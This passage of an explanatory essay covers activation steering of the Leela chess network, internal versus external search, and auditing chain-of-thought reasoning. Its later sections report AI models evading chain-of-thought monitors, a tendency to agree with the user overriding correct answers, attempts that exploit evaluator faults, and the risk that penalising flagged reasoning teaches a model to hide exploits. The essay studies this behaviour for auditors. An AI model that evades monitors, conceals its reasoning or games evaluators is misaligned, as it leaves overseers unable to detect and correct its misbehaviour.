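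#### What the value head was evaluating

Leela's network has a second output stage, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the network's preferred move.

The value head was evaluating two later positions, each one move after the puzzle position, so this result does not show that the two halves of the network gave conflicting outputs for the same position. At the puzzle position, the value head's average estimate was a 21.6 per cent chance of winning, with a draw the most likely result. After the right move, the winning chance averaged 75.6 per cent. An auditor who compares these estimates has to record which position each one belongs to.

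#### Steering the network away from safe play

In the forgotten puzzles, the right move usually starts an attack, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice. The network instead favoured a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a bias towards safe play, which makes sense in most games but fails in these positions.

The researchers measured safety with formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score on average. The moves preferred by later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

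They then changed the network's activations while it was running, a method called steering:

h′ = h + α · m · v

Here h is the activation vector for a square, v is a direction of length 1 that increases the network's preference for a concept, and m is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer. The strength α can be positive or negative. The best setting reduced the preference for limiting the opponent's threats at the fourteenth layer, with α = −0.5, so the change to h was half as long as the average activation vector.

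This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the set used to choose the setting. On the 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that the network had previously failed, but failed 129 that the network had previously solved. Settings chosen on half of these puzzles raised the share solved on the other half from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. Random directions helped much less.

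#### What such interventions can prove

The logit lens and the classifier show that information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Cutting a connection inside the network is a but-for test of whether the output depends on that connection. Steering shows that pushing the activations in a certain direction is enough to change the output. It does not prove that a push in the opposite direction caused the original output.

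That gap matters here because the right first move in 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive should help whatever the original fault was. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and in those cases it can't have been restoring an answer it had dropped.

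Sandmann and colleagues offer two replies. They tested whether steering works merely by promoting captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that steering with three of the four safety concepts worked better than this would predict. They also steered the network at an early layer and traced the effect through the later ones. This steering recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain on them appeared in the final layer. This fits the idea that steering weakens something in the final layer that suppresses the right move.

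The most cautious reading is that the final layer often suppresses a correct move and that pushing against safe play often prevents this. The study does not identify the mechanism, and the researchers assigned the label "safety" using another program's formulas. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks, but the causal tests covered only one network.

#### How search behaves on these positions

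Leela normally uses its network inside a tree search, and the study's appendix shows that search corrects most of the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the program with different search budgets, measured in nodes (positions searched). They also tested a version that took its move probabilities from the fourteenth layer instead of the fifteenth, with the value head unchanged.

| Right first move played, by nodes searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
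|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, normal network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten puzzles, fourteenth layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved puzzles, normal network | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved puzzles, fourteenth layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

With one node, the program plays the network's first choice. A longer search eventually tries the right move, gets a high value for the resulting position and returns to that move. On the forgotten puzzles, the final layer delays this by lowering the right move's prior. But the layer helps on the solved puzzles when the search budget is very small, so engineers should not simply remove it as a defect.

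When a search limited to 8 nodes chooses a wrong move, a complete log would show that the right move had a low prior and few or no visits. A but-for test could confirm that a higher prior or a larger budget would have changed the choice. Neither would show that the right move had ranked higher one layer earlier in the network. An auditor with the checkpoint and the recorded position can check this by recomputing the activations, so the system doesn't need to log them during the run.

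Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had taught the network the wrong answer. They ran the search that produces its training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and the right move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. Learning from these positions would therefore have favoured the right move, but they probably never came up in training.

A system that relies on a language model to write candidates has less protection than Leela, because search can't select a solution that the model never writes. Sandmann and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in text before answering, have a similar problem. Training samples complete attempts and rewards the successful ones, so it can't reinforce an approach that the model's preferences keep out of the sample. They haven't tested this hypothesis on language models.

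### When the search happens inside the model

In Leela, the network looks ahead internally, separately from the tree search around it, and only the tree search leaves a log. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that moved a search from outside a language model to inside it. The 2.7-billion-parameter model, trained on text records of board games, could track the board, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each.

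For external search, a separate program ran an AlphaZero-style tree search and called the model for these tasks. The model's estimated chess rating, based on games against versions of Stockfish, was about 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. The first 100 simulations add only 65 Elo points, so the paper's headline gain of about 300 needs close to the largest search budget.

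An auditor could misread the log of this external search in two ways. First, as in TTT-Discover, P and Q share a source, because the program calculates P from the model's value estimates, with a small uniform component mixed in. Second, the program assigns a value of minus infinity to any node where it can't parse the model's output, so a formatting error could look like a lost position in the log.

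For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model on search trees written as text. The model then produced a tree and a final move in a single call. It played better when it could write a larger tree. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. In one example, the model's first estimate favoured a queen move to d6. After writing three lines one step further, it picked a queen capture on g6, the only winning move.

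No outside program keeps visit counts or values during such a call, but the stored output contains the written tree. An auditor can recalculate which move that tree favours and compare it with the model's choice. A mismatch proves that the model did not follow the tree, but a match is weaker evidence that it did, because the model might have chosen the move some other way and written a tree to fit. To test this, the auditor can change one value in the written tree, have the model continue from there and see whether its final move changes.

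Reasoning models have since made search in text common, though their text rarely has the regular structure of a game tree. The studies of Leela show that some look-ahead can happen without any text.

| Where the search happens | Example | What the log can contain |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate program | AlphaZero, or Schultz and colleagues' external search | Every node, with its values and visits |
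| In the model's text | Their internal search, or a reasoning model | The steps that the model wrote |
| In the activations | Leela's internal look-ahead | Only the input and output, unless someone recomputes the activations |

Recent changes in model design could move more of the work into the bottom row. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more computation for each word they write by passing data through the same layers several times. The safety experts it quoted feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

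### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

The search tree doesn't explain why a choice was made, and a reasoning model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, may not fully explain it either. In the sorting example, the model might write that it chose radix sort because the numbers are short. The model produces that sentence in the same way as the code, and the sentence may leave out something that affected the choice. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

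Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but a tendency to agree with the user overrode it in later layers. The failing-step experiments by Zheng and colleagues also found information in the activations that was missing from the answers. These studies compare activations with answers, not with long written reasoning, so they show that an answer can omit information the activations contain, but they don't measure how often written reasoning is unfaithful.

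The most recent evidence on written reasoning is about a related property, monitorability. The Astra system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tested monitorability with and without giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

Astra's model card reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's monitorability was also significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. A long chain of thought is therefore not necessarily informative.

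In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI accepts that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, which it says suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

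The last point concerns only how often the model misbehaves. A model can misbehave less often while its misbehavior becomes harder to detect. All of these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own model.

A chain of thought can also be monitorable or faithful without being both. It might reveal a plan to cheat but misdescribe how the model wrote the code, or describe the work accurately in a shorthand that no monitor can follow. But when a model misbehaves and its reasoning shows no trace of it, the reasoning has omitted something that matters to an auditor. Lower monitorability is therefore a reason to be less confident that something missing from a chain of thought didn't happen.

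#### Testing the reasoning in a recorded run

An auditor who has the checkpoint can test a particular influence directly. Suppose the prompt for the sorting routine contained an engineer's comment recommending radix sort. The auditor samples 200 attempts with the comment and 200 without it. In this made-up case, 120 of the attempts with the comment use radix sort, compared with 20 of those without it.

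Ignoring sampling error, at least 100 of the 120 programs used radix sort because of the comment. If the comment appears in the reasoning for only 30 of the 120, at least 70 programs depended on it even though their reasoning never mentions it. An auditor who relied on the reasoning alone would have credited the model with an idea that came from a person.

The test covers only influences that someone has thought of, and its result applies only to that prompt and checkpoint. In a system that learns during the run, updates can change the result. TTT-Discover's reward depends on the final solution, so an update can make reasoning more likely when it accompanies a good program, even if that reasoning does not describe how the model arrived at the program. The auditor should repeat the test on an early and a late checkpoint.

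### Why imperfect reasoning is still worth keeping

The case for keeping these texts is that they can expose a problem even if they can't rule one out. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. OpenAI has also said that monitoring the chain of thought helped researchers reduce misbehaviour, and has announced additional monitoring for its new model. These are the company's own claims, but the case for keeping the texts doesn't depend on them.

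Suppose that 1 per cent of the 25,600 attempts in a run exploit a fault in the evaluator. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 60 per cent of these attempts and 1 per cent of the others. The rates are invented.

| | Attempts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the fault | 256 | 154 |
| Honest | 25,344 | 253 |

About 38 per cent of the flagged attempts are real exploits. An engineer who examines ten of them at random will almost certainly find at least one and can then repair the evaluator. The 102 exploits that the monitor missed hardly matter for discovering the fault.

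If the monitor catches only 10 per cent of exploits, it flags 26 of them, along with the same 253 false alarms. Only 9 per cent of the flags are then real, and a sample of ten flags may well include no real exploits. A fall in monitorability therefore means that finding a fault takes more work, even if the evidence is still in the log. If the model never mentions one kind of exploit, reading more attempts won't help, and only independent tests of the programs will reveal it.

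An auditor can learn much less about a single program from the same monitor. With the 60 per cent detection rate, an unflagged winner still has a 0.4 per cent chance of being an exploit, down from 1 per cent before anyone read its reasoning. The true figure is probably higher, because exploits earn high scores and the winner is the highest-scoring attempt. The auditor still has to test the program itself.

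Operators should also keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. If flagged attempts receive less reward, the updates favour reasoning that avoids flags. Honest attempts avoid flags, but so do exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. After fifty such updates, the number of flags might have fallen because the model stopped exploiting the evaluator, or only because it stopped mentioning the exploits in its reasoning.
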